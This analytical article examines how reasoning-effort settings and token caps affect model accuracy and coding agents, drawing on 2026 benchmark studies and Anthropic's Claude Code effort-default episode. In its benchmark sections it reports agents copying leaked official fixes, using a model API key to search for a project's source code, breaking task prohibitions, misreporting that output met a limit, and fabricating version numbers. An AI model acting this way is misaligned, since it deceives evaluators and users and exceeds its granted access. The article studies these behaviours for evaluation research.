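Checking probably had little to do with the crossover. At 1,500 tokens, the elaborate system could write only one draft and make no repairs, so the checker could not replace a bad answer. The system averaged two model calls per question at that budget, one for the plan and one for the draft, which suggests that the check used no tokens. Better searches are a more likely reason for the early lead. Second drafts and repairs became possible at 3,000 tokens, but the lead stayed between three and five points from 1,500 upwards. The experiment shows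 that a compulsory plan can use too much of a very small budget. Measuring what checking adds would require running the elaborate system with the checker turned off.

### When more room adds nothing, or does harm

Doubling a token cap often leaves accuracy almost unchanged. The models in the study by Wang and colleagues averaged 77.2% at 32,000 tokens and 77.1% at 64,000. Srivastava and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 scored 97% on their basic maths problems at low, medium and high effort, though it wrote about 8% more at higher levels. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 92% with thinking disabled to 93%, then fell back to 92% at its largest budget.

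The truncation formula predicts a flat stretch like this once nearly every response finishes, because a higher cap can't help a model that would have stopped anyway. A flat curve on easy questions is therefore weak evidence about hard ones, where the same model may still reach the cap before finishing.

Inverse scaling is a more serious challenge because accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, so p itself would decline in the formula. The best-known demonstration is *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, by Gema and colleagues, from July 2025. Its tasks included simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details, which increasingly distracted Claude models as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions but were more easily misled when a question resembled a familiar problem. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke inverse scaling, so the results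 prove that it exists but can't show how common it is in ordinary work.

Later work suggests it is widespread, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) gave four models the same questions under caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. Depending on the model and the question set, between 3% and 19% of questions went from right to wrong at some higher cap, even counting only finished responses. They attribute this to overthinking.

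Their design makes that explanation doubtful. The cap was an outside limit on output, and they had turned off random sampling, so a model should write the same text under every cap until one of them cuts it off. A response that finished within 1,024 tokens should be identical under a cap of 2,048. If the answer changed, the extra room can't be the reason. Small numerical differences between runs are a more likely cause, and Nie and colleagues saw scores shift by about five points between types of hardware with random sampling off. The four models also rarely stumbled on the same questions, which fits this explanation. Running each question several times under the same cap would show how many answers change by chance.

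Caps can also create the appearance of inverse scaling, where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write less, its average length fell from 6,252 tokens to 2,313 and its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 68.3%. But the test had a cap of 8,192 tokens, and the original model averaged 7,737 on the hardest problems, so many of its responses must have run into the limit. Some of the improvement came from finishing more responses within the cap, rather than from avoiding errors caused by longer reasoning.

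### Unfinished reasoning or worse reasoning

A model may score low under a cap because it was reasoning as well as usual and was stopped, or because the limit made it reason badly. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which happened, or even how many responses were stopped. Skywork-R1V3, for example, scored 61.6% at 1,024 tokens. If finished responses were right 76% of the time, that score would be consistent with 81% of responses finishing and the rest earning nothing, or with 72% finishing and the rest being guesses among four options.

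In *LLM Complexity* (2026), the model writes one long piece of reasoning for each problem, up to 16,000 tokens. The researchers cut that text at each budget from 1,000 tokens up and ask the model to answer from what remains. Since every version comes from the same reasoning, any loss of accuracy must come from stopping early.

Generating new responses for each cap mostly measures F(B) again if the model is unaware of the cap. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* ran this kind of test with caps from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. At the smallest cap, between 78% and 100% of the unmodified models' responses were unfinished.

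To detect worse reasoning, researchers could again compare runs that differ only in what the model is told about its budget, this time using questions it can finish within the limit. They could first run each question several times without a cap and keep those on which the model reliably finishes within, say, 800 tokens. In new runs, they would tell the model about a 1,000-token limit in half of the attempts. If a response still ran over, they would make a separate call to get its answer. If accuracy were 90% without the warning and 80% with it, truncation couldn't explain the difference. If accuracy stayed the same, losses on questions that need more tokens would more likely come from reaching the limit.

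The runs without a cap matter because models can stop too soon even without a limit. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave agents visual puzzles, such as finding an object under one of several cups, and told them to answer only once the evidence identified the answer. Before each move, the agents listed which answers were still possible. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the agents' own lists still had several answers, untrained agents answered anyway between 3% and 68% of the time, depending on the model and the puzzle. The truncation formula would count each of those guesses as a finished response.

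## How effort settings change success and checking in agents

An agent at low effort decides when the job is done, so it can hand over work it hasn't tested. In tests from 2026, average success usually falls as effort falls, but the drop ranges from nothing to an agent's entire score.

### Average success

Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026), in *Argo-Bench*, simulated a New York food delivery company and gave agents 210 jobs using its records, such as forecasting courier pay and banning fraudulent accounts. A program graded each job, usually from 0 to 100, against facts that the agents couldn't see. These are the mean scores for six of the 14 models:

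| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | not offered |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |

Opus 5.5's score drops by about 4 points, then 6, then 17 as effort is turned down one step at a time. The token-price arithmetic predicts this pattern of small early losses and a large final one. Sonnet 5.5 shows nearly the opposite pattern, losing 11.5 points on the first step down, 14.9 on the second and 5.9 on the third, so the small first loss for Opus is a poor guide to Sonnet. Each agent did each job only once per effort level, and the uncertainty on an overall score is between 2 and 8 points either way, so the small dips at high effort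 for Gemini and Muse could be chance.

*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026), a report on the blog of the web framework Ruby on Rails, compared models at their default effort setting and at the highest available. At each setting, each model attempted 20 feature requests for a web application called Fizzy three times, for a total of 60 runs.

| Model | Levels compared | Success | Total cost |
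|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | medium, max | 35% → 53% | $150 → $398 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium, max | 18% → 28% | $45 → $221 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | medium, max | 0% → 27% | $1.69 → $29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | high, max | 25% → 32% | $591 → $902 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | high, max | 32% → 32% | $548 → $1,146 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium, high | 28% → 23% | $175 → $191 |

The larger gains for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's may reflect the settings compared, because the GPT models started from medium effort and the Claude models from high. The highest setting also made OpenAI's models reason roughly three to eight times as much per step, compared with increases of about 60% for Claude Opus and 3% for Gemini. The small Claude gains suggest that users lose little by going from max back to high, but they don't show what happens at low. Gemini's loss amounts to three runs, all on requests that it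 had solved in two attempts out of three at medium effort, so chance is a likely explanation.

In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) had agents spend a working day in a simulated office, where other language models played their coworkers. The agents' everyday tasks were easy in themselves but required knowing what to promise, share or leave to someone else. Each of the 100 tasks was run three times at each effort setting. All nine models tested at two effort levels scored higher at the higher one. The gains for Opus 5.5 (26.3 points) and GPT-6.2 Astra (13.5 points) were too large to attribute to chance. The other seven models gained between 1.7 and 8.7 points, which was too little to distinguish from noise with that number of runs.

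Each check in their grading either requires an action or forbids one, so the results separate two kinds of carelessness. Agents missed 12.5% of the required actions at the higher effort level and 17.9% at the lower. They broke 25.1% of the prohibitions at the higher level and 27.9% at the lower. Cutting effort therefore mostly led agents to skip required actions. It made them only slightly more likely to break prohibitions, partly because they already broke them so often. This gives only limited support to Jiang and Tang's account of rule-breaking under pressure, which fits hard caps better than effort settings.

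### Faults on the first attempt

Average scores can hide much of what users notice, especially when a grader gives credit for work the agent repaired later. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026), agents repeatedly built the same web application from one detailed specification. A human evaluator tried 14 features of each result, giving 3 points to a feature that worked at once and 2 to one that worked after the evaluator described the symptom and the agent fixed it.

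Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same at both effort settings, averaging 41.0 points out of 42 at high effort and 41.8 at extra-high, but it needed much more correction at high effort. Only 5 of 18 runs at high effort needed no repair, compared with 16 of 18 at extra-high, and the evaluator had to send 16 corrective prompts instead of 3. Extra-high effort raised the median cost by 9% to 29%, depending on the condition. A user who chose high effort instead would save money but have to step in about five times as often.

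Most of the faults at high effort appeared when the evaluator first tried to install or start the program. The agent may have been unable to detect some of them, because it tested its work in its own environment and the evaluator used a Windows machine. Giving the agent a tool for operating the finished application in a browser raised the median cost by 42% to 68% and didn't make first attempts more reliable. The tool let the agent inspect the interface, which is possible only once the application starts.

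The benefit of extra effort disappeared when the instructions included a paragraph asking for a polished, modern look. Only one run in six was free of faults at each effort level. Mehta added these runs several weeks later and left them out of the main comparison. Including them changes the result to 6 of 24 fault-free runs at high effort and 17 of 24 at extra-high, which is still a large difference. However, all the runs used one application and one evaluator, and they were not randomly assigned to conditions.

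### Tasks that are lost when effort rises

None of this shows whether a particular task that succeeds at low effort would also succeed at high effort. Sun and colleagues tested this directly with eight models and four benchmarks. Two benchmarks used single questions, from AIME and GPQA Diamond, and the models attempted each question several times. The other two, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Bench Pro, required agents. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks. SWE-Bench Pro is a collection of repairs to real software, and the group sampled 44 of them. To save money, they ran each agent task once per effort level.

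The tasks a model solved at higher effort often didn't include all the tasks it had solved at lower effort. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high, gaining five tasks and losing eight. All eight models had at least one Terminal-Bench task that they solved at their lowest effort level but failed at their highest.

Chance could explain this difference. Thirteen tasks changed result between GPT-5.6-sol's two runs, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur about 58% of the time. The number of changes is also small. In the office tasks that Barres and colleagues repeated, two runs of the same model at the same effort level disagreed on 13% to 31% of tasks, depending on the model, which would be 12 to 28 tasks out of 89. The benchmarks differ, but it seems likely that running GPT-5.6-sol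 twice at high effort would have produced about as many gains and losses as raising its effort did.

Sun and colleagues also analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per effort level. They counted a task as solved if any of the four runs passed, so a model lost a task only if it had solved it at the lower level and failed all four runs at the higher one. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained seven from high to extra-high effort, falling from 90 solved tasks to 85. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gained 18 and lost eight from high to max.

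Running a task four times at each effort level makes it less likely that the task will look lost by chance, but it can still happen. If an agent has a 30% chance of success at both levels, it will pass at least once in four attempts 76% of the time and fail all four 24% of the time. It will therefore pass at the lower level and fail every run at the higher one in 18% of comparisons. Chance would also often produce a split like Sonnet 5's 12 to seven, and the group describes the rate of such reversals as comparable to chance. The experiments therefore don't establish that extra effort makes an agent worse at any given task. They show that an agent may fail a single run at a higher level on a task it could pass at a lower one, which is why the group favours starting low and raising effort only after a failed check.

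### How much checking disappears

Sun and colleagues studied checking by having Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps of agents' trajectories using a detailed list of behaviours. They counted three kinds of step as verification: planning a check, running a command to check something, and confirming that a result matched what the agent expected. The sample was 30 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 30 from SWE-Bench Pro. They compared each model's lowest and highest effort levels, leaving out runs with reasoning switched off.

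On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 passed at both low effort and its highest effort level, its average number of checking steps nearly doubled, from 6.6 at low effort to 12.3 at the highest level. On tasks it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked more at their highest level, whether they passed the tasks at both levels or failed them at both.

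The comparison includes only tasks that had the same outcome at low and high effort. The checks missing at low effort evidently weren't needed on those tasks, but the comparison excludes any task where a check changed the outcome. Tasks that failed at low effort and passed at high effort would be informative, but the group doesn't give separate counts for them. The counts also mix commands that check something with text that only mentions checking.

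Agents at low effort do less of everything, so fewer checks don't necessarily mean that they cut checking more than other work. In the labelled text, evaluation changed more than any other kind of behaviour as effort rose, which suggests that low effort does cut it disproportionately. The Rails trial suggests otherwise. At its default setting, GPT-5.6 Luna took 19 steps and three minutes per run, and Kryukov and colleagues say that it guessed. At max effort, it took 90 steps and ran the test suite five times as often. The number of steps also rose almost fivefold, so the rate of testing per step hardly changed.

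### Checks that don't help

An agent can also check more and still miss a requirement it must meet to pass. In a Terminal-Bench task called dna-insert, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output satisfied a numerical limit, but the output failed the benchmark's test. The low-effort run passed. In another task, sanitize-git-repo, GLM-5.2 checked more at max effort but also rewrote the repository's history, which removed a commit it was supposed to preserve. Its lower-effort run left the commit alone and passed.

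Agents can also run tests without making progress. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that already had a clear test result but ran the same tests again without changing the code. In other cases there was a better reason for the repetition. One agent ran a single test eight times within nine steps because it kept filtering the output in ways that hid the cause of the failure. Anyone who audits an agent by counting test runs, as some Claude Code users have done, should therefore also check whether the agent changed anything between runs.

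A task from Argo-Bench shows what useful checking involves. Agents had to work out whether discount offers had paid off among members and non-members of a loyalty scheme. The membership dates in the company's contracts were misleading, because a member whose payment failed lost the benefits after seven days while the contract stayed open for weeks. Across 47 combinations of model and effort, only three runs produced the right table. They came from Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, all at extra-high effort, and the same three models failed at every lower level.

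GPT-6.1 Sol first built its list of members from contract dates. It then compared the list with one day's orders and found 1,057 orders from supposed members who had received no benefit. It rebuilt the list from billing records but left out the seven-day grace period, which produced 903 errors where customers missing from the list had received the benefit. After it rebuilt the list again, only seven mismatches remained.

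Some of the failed runs checked their work too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at high effort made much the same comparison, found 1,363 suspicious orders and tried two new rules. It chose the rule that conflicted with 1,247 orders over the one that conflicted with 976. Opus 5.5 at high effort confirmed that nearly everyone who received a benefit was on its list of members, but didn't look for people on the list who had received none. Both agents had seen enough of the data to suspect a problem or find one, but settled for an answer before resolving it. Counting checks wouldn't distinguish their runs very well from the successful ones.

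### Looking up the answer

Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol took far fewer shortcuts on SWE-Bench Pro at low effort than at extra-high, the opposite of what you might expect if low effort made agents hasty in the human sense. The test environment accidentally contained the history of each piece of software, including the change that had fixed the fault. The agent read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. In one example, it solved a task from the code and the description with reasoning switched off. The run at extra-high cost more than five times as much. In that run, the agent did similar work, then found the official fix, copied it over its own file and confirmed that the two matched exactly.

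The group then removed the history and blocked most internet access. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high, but the restrictions stopped it. Without these look-ups, much of the benefit of higher effort disappeared. GPT-5.6-sol's success rate had risen from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at extra-high in the original environment, but it was 59.1% at both settings in the corrected one. For GPT-5.6-luna, a gain of 45 points shrank to nine. Averaged over the eight models, the gain from the lowest to the highest reasoning level fell from about 26 points to about eight.

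The figures for individual models are rough because there were only 44 tasks, with one run each, but all eight gains shrank. A scoring rule that counted any repair costing more than $5 as a failure, even if it worked, may have contributed, since expensive repairs are more common at high effort.

The Rails trial had a similar problem with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. In the first round of tests, the model's success rate rose from 12% at the default effort setting to 37% at max. Kryukov and colleagues then read the logs and found that in 22 of the 60 max runs, the agent had used the key for its own model to call another model that could search the web for Fizzy's source code. After they removed the agent's access to the key, the success rate at max was 17%.

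An agent that can do more work has more chances to find a shortcut of this kind. In ordinary work, looking for an existing fix may be what the user wants. On a benchmark, it exaggerates how much high effort helps, and therefore how much performance drops when effort is lowered.

### Less reasoning, longer runs

Switching reasoning off can make an agent's run longer. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that the agent averaged 21.5 model calls per task with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Runs with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much overall, because the extra calls raised the charge for rereading the conversation about twelvefold.

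A hurried person usually finishes sooner, but Luna seems instead to have replaced thinking with trial and error at the command line. Inkling may have benefited from something similar, since it solved 42.7% of the Terminal-Bench tasks with reasoning off, compared with 31.5% at low effort and 37.1% at max. Even when an agent does reason, low effort can also use more tokens per solved task than a higher setting. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with unfamiliar tools, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort and 9,741 at medium.

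The number of thinking tokens poorly predicts how much an agent will get done. In the simulated office, GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort wrote an average of six reasoning tokens over a working day of 22 turns and passed 55.1% of tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort wrote more than 41,000 and passed 55.3%.

### Overthinking in agents

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), an influential earlier study, is good evidence that higher effort did not reliably help the agents it tested, but poor evidence that it harmed them. The study ran agents on nine benchmarks covering coding, web use, science and customer service. The paper's summary reports that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but in the detailed results, higher effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, which includes cases where it made no difference. If effort had no effect, we would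 expect at least 18 comparisons to show no improvement.

The models were also much older. They included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1, which the group ran with no reasoning and with high reasoning, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which it ran at low and high effort. Newer models gain more consistently from higher effort, perhaps because their makers trained them to use effort levels in long agent tasks. The benchmarks have also changed, so the improvement can't be credited to training alone.

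Overthinking still occurs in recent models. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on computer-use tasks with a limit of 20 steps. Raising effort from low to high helped five models, made no clear difference to four and harmed one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose success rate fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. It repeated the same reasoning from step to step without making progress on the task, and it ran out of steps in 91.9% of its failed rounds.

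Comparing different models on the same tasks would have given a misleading picture of how effort affects success. The models that wrote the most reasoning tended to succeed least often, even though half of them improved when their own effort was raised. A model may reason at length because a task is hard for it, so a long trajectory can accompany failure without causing it.

Gemini failed partly because a higher effort level encouraged longer work while the step limit stayed the same. Other tests have the same conflict between effort and limits. Terminal-Bench stops each task after a set time, which could explain some of the tasks that models lost at higher effort. In the Rails trial, two of Fable's max-effort runs hit a 90-minute limit. In Argo-Bench, all 65 runs that filled the context window were from Qwen 3.8 Max, and Tomitsuka and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning filled it sooner.

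Barres and colleagues handled time limits better than most. When runs by Opus 5.5 at max effort or by GPT-6 Astra at either effort level reached the one-hour limit without passing, the group repeated them with a two-hour limit. None of the nine models had a lower average at the higher effort level. This suggests that some reported harm from higher effort comes from a limit that the researchers didn't raise along with it.

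Even where extra effort does no harm, it can add a lot of cost for little improvement. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* reports tests of one OpenAI model, Sol, in three different agent programs. Raising its effort from medium to high increased successful repairs from 164 to 167 out of 249, while the mean cost per run (2026) rose from $0.37 to $0.92, or about $45 for each additional repair. Two of the three programs did best on repairs at medium effort, but all three did best at writing tests at high effort.

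### What repeated runs would settle

At higher effort, Opus 5.5 solved more tasks in the simulated office, but it solved many of them inconsistently. Over three runs at low effort, it solved 7% of tasks every time and another 30% once or twice. At max effort, those figures were 24% and 47%, and the share of tasks it never solved fell from 63% to 29%.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the question. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in an agent's success on a single task from 80% to 70%, researchers would need about 290 runs at each effort level. A fall from 80% to 40% would need only about 20. Averages over many tasks need fewer runs of each task because every task contributes information, which is why the evidence on average success is much better than the evidence on individual tasks.

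He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, show one way to use fewer runs. They asked two coding agents to build statistical models of how people play a word game, and varied the effort level together with the amount and choice of training data. Each of the 144 combinations was run only once, but there were six runs at each effort level for any one agent, task and measure of success. This design can reveal a general effect of effort, but not how much an agent's results would vary if the same combination were repeated.

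A small follow-up would be enough to test whether the losses Sun and colleagues found were due to chance. It could rerun the eight Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at high effort but failed at extra-high, ten times each at both levels. If the losses were chance, the two levels would do about equally well in those 160 new runs. If extra-high effort were really worse by 20 points or more, the difference would probably show up. The count would have to exclude the original runs because they were used to choose the tasks.

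To test whether skipped checks cause the failures at low effort, researchers could run low-effort agents in two versions of the same program, one of which accepts finished work only after the agent has run the tests and seen the result. If this requirement raised success most of the way to the high-effort score, skipped checks would explain most of the loss. If success barely changed, the main problem must arise earlier, when the agent decides what the task requires or how to approach it.

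## Claude Code's lower default effort in 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort of Claude Code, its coding agent, so many people who hadn't chosen the change began working with an agent that thought less. This was close to a natural experiment, an event that changes one condition for many people without a researcher assigning it, but other changes overlapped with this one.

| Change | Began | Reversed |
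|---|---|---|
| The model decides how long to think (adaptive thinking) | 9 February | Not reversed |
| Default effort drops from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April for API, cloud, Team and Enterprise users; week of 20 April for Pro and Max subscribers |
| A bug keeps deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| The system prompt limits the words between tool calls | 16 April | 20 April |

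Most of these dates come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem published on 23 April. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave the first date on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. The postmortem dates the return to high effort to 7 April, but Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) limits that day's change to business and API users. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) announces the change for Pro and Max subscribers two weeks later. People on the Max plan therefore had the lower default for about seven weeks, rather than the five implied by the postmortem's date.

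### Anthropic's reasons

Claude Opus 4.6 defaulted to high effort when it launched in Claude Code in February. Users soon complained that it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that it used up too much of their usage limits. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort did slightly worse on most tasks but was much faster and avoided the occasional very long wait. Cherny called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users.

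Users then told Anthropic that they would rather start at high effort and turn it down for simple tasks. The company now calls the medium default "the wrong tradeoff". It doesn't say how much worse medium effort scored, so it's hard to tell whether its tests underestimated the loss or it misjudged how much users would mind. Saving a few seconds on each of a hundred requests may not make up for having to redo one long job.

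Some users suspected another motive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported widespread speculation that the company was short of computing power. Anthropic later acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*), but it denies ever degrading its models on purpose. Both explanations could be true, since a default that saves users tokens also saves Anthropic computing power.

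### What the log audit counted

In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, posted an audit of one heavy user's logs on GitHub, which turned scattered complaints into a public dispute. The user, Ben Vanik, published a copy under his username as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The audit covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April.

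| Period | File reads per edit | Edits to files not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January – 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February – 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 – 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The agent also rewrote whole files more often instead of editing part of them. The audit concluded that Claude had stopped researching code before changing it.

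These figures count tool calls, which even people who distrust reasoning text accept as evidence of what an agent did. They measure checks made before an edit. The audit has no comparable count of tests run afterwards, so it can't show whether the agent also stopped verifying finished work.

Thinking was harder to measure because Claude Code began hiding it on 5 March, and from 12 March the logs contained no thinking text. Each block of thinking still came with a signature, a long string of characters. According to McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, the signature contains the model's reasoning in encrypted form, so more reasoning should produce a longer signature. In 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and visible text, the audit found a correlation of 0.971 between their lengths. It used signature length to estimate that the median block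 of thinking had about 2,200 characters up to 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 from 12 March.

This way of tracking hidden text has limits. McCanna points out that the visible text is itself a summary, so the estimates give the length of the summary, not of the full reasoning. After 12 March there was no text left to compare, so nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the relationship still held. The median also leaves out turns with no thinking, and there may have been many of these, since the logs contain about 13 tool calls for every block of thinking.

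### Why the audit can't isolate the lower default

The audit attributes the decline to a loss of thinking that coincided with Anthropic hiding the thinking text, and it doesn't record the sessions' effort level. Its figures show that most of the loss of thinking came earlier. Estimated thinking had already fallen by two-thirds in late February, before Anthropic hid the text or lowered the default effort. After 12 March, it was only about 17% lower than in late February.

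File reads per edit followed a similar pattern. They had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the default changed. They averaged about 3.0 over that week and the next, then about 1.9 over the four weeks from 9 March. The lower default may explain some of the later drop, but it can't explain the larger, earlier one.

The launch of Opus 4.6 is a more likely cause of the first drop. Cherny dates both the launch and the switch to adaptive thinking to 9 February, so most of the audit's "good" period probably reflects an older model that used fixed thinking budgets.

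Vanik's work also changed. In February, he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. By early March, he was running five to ten or more across ten projects. The audit counts 72 edits as unread in the first period, or 6.2% of the total, which implies about 1,160 edits in two weeks. The same calculation gives about 14,900 for the 16 days from 8 March. An agent making small changes to two familiar subsystems may need a different amount of reading from dozens of agents working on ten projects, whatever their effort level.

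The count of unread edits also overstates how often the agent changed files it had never read. Until 1 April, Claude Code's editing tool generally required the agent to have read a file before changing it, so the agent must have read many of the "unread" files earlier in the session, before the stretch of recent tool calls that the audit examined. On 13 March, Anthropic also gave Max subscribers a context window of a million tokens by default, which let the agent keep old file contents in context for longer. Rereading a file would still be wise if it had changed since.

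Vanik wrote a program to stop Claude from quitting early, and it produced the most striking figure in the audit. The program searched the agent's closing message for phrases such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue", and made the agent carry on if it found one. It triggered 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But Vanik added each phrase after seeing Claude use it, so the program was designed around behaviour he had already noticed. It also relied on a data field that Claude Code didn't supply until 18 February, after the good period had ended, so its count of zero doesn't measure how often Claude used those phrases in early February. Searching all the old logs for the same phrases would have been a fairer test.

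Claude wrote the audit, and some of the numbers in it are inconsistent. The audit gives a total of 173 triggers, but its counts by type of phrase add up to 149 and its counts by day add up to 176. It also reports an 80-fold rise in requests to the model between February and March. The February figure of 1,498 requests is hard to believe, because the percentages in the tool-use table imply about 16,000 tool calls in the two weeks to 12 February, or more than ten for every request made in the whole month. The closing note is a request for Anthropic to restore Claude's ability to think. Claude wrote it while reading logs of earlier sessions, so it isn't evidence of what limited the model in those sessions.

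The decline may still have been real, since other users complained independently and Anthropic did find faults. But the audit doesn't compare people who had the lower default with people who didn't. Anthropic could do this, because from 7 April until the week of 20 April its business customers were back on high effort while Pro and Max subscribers were still on medium. It could measure how much each group's results changed after 7 April. The bug fix and the word limit also fell in that period, but they would affect both groups, so their effects would largely cancel out.

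### Fabrications on turns without reasoning

In his first reply to the audit, Cherny said that hiding the model's thinking from users did not reduce how much it thought. He attributed the drop in thinking to adaptive thinking and the medium default effort, and told users who wanted more thinking to set the effort to high.

Several replied that they already had. One said Claude was rushing to finish more, even at high effort, and another sent Cherny transcripts of sessions that had gone wrong. About five hours after his first reply, Cherny commented again as bcherny that all five transcripts he had read used high effort throughout. In them, Claude had invented a version number for the payment service Stripe, the end of a code that identifies a software revision, and a list of software packages. It had done no reasoning on the turns where it made these things up, while the turns with deep reasoning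 were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off for now.

This is the most direct link in the episode between a lack of thinking and a particular error, and it points to adaptive thinking rather than the lower default as the cause. The link is plausible because a model that answers immediately may never consider whether it needs to look up a version number, even though doing so is easy.

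Still, the transcripts came from one user, who had chosen them because something had gone wrong. Turns without reasoning are common in agents, and most probably cause no trouble. If four out of five turns had no reasoning, three unrelated fabrications would all fall on such turns about half the time by chance. To tell whether skipping reasoning causes fabrication, Anthropic would need to compare fabrication rates on turns with and without reasoning, for requests of similar difficulty. The user who sent the transcripts switched adaptive thinking off and soon reported more bad results, including another invented answer. Someone else in the thread said switching it off had helped enormously.

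### Forgetting earlier reasoning

The bug of 26 March deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from the conversation, but didn't reduce how much Claude thought. Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning so that on later turns the model can see why it made an edit or ran a command.

The fault began with an attempt to save money and time. Anthropic's servers store a copy of each active conversation, which makes new requests faster and cheaper, and discard it after a period of inactivity. A user who returns later must pay for the whole conversation to be processed again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) relays an extreme example from Cherny, in which a single message in a 900,000-token conversation uses up much of the user's allowance. Anthropic decided that when a user came back after more than an hour, it would remove old reasoning once.

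Instead, Claude Code removed earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. For example, if Claude had rejected a simple repair because it would break another program, a few turns later it could still see the code it had written, but not why it had avoided the simpler repair, and it might well try that repair. Users reported this kind of forgetfulness and repetition.

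If reasoning works as text added to the prompt, as Kambhampati and colleagues suggest, deleting it should also have done some harm here, but the postmortem doesn't measure that. The bug also worked against the purpose of the change. Because reasoning was deleted on each turn, the stored copy of the conversation no longer matched, and the servers had to process more of it afresh. Anthropic believes this is why some users ran through their limits unusually fast.

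The company describes the bug as a corner case, but some people normally worked in the way that triggered it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had 11 idle sessions open when he wrote about the postmortem in a post with the same title, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026). He estimated that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

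### Shorter messages between tool calls

The third cut limited what Claude wrote to the user. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added a system prompt instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. The instruction didn't limit thinking or the number of steps.

Several weeks of tests had found no loss of quality. During its investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limit. A small loss on one evaluation is modest evidence that the limit reduced quality, and Anthropic says it did so in combination with other changes to the prompt.

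The postmortem doesn't explain how a limit on messages could make code worse. One possibility is that the model does some of its thinking in the messages. On a turn with no reasoning, a sentence or two before the next command may be the only place where the model compares what it has found with what the user asked for. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ similarly suggested that the demand for brevity led Claude to skip rereading its sources and stop describing its checks. Nobody has tested that theory, but counting file reads and test runs with and without the instruction would be an easy way to do so.

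The audit ended on 1 April, so the word limit did not affect its results. The memory bug could have affected only its last week, when interruptions rose from 5.9 to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls.

### Why the tests missed it

Anthropic's internal tests had shown a small loss from the lower default, which the company accepted, but the tests did not catch the other two problems. InfoQ's statement that they failed to catch any of the three therefore isn't quite right.

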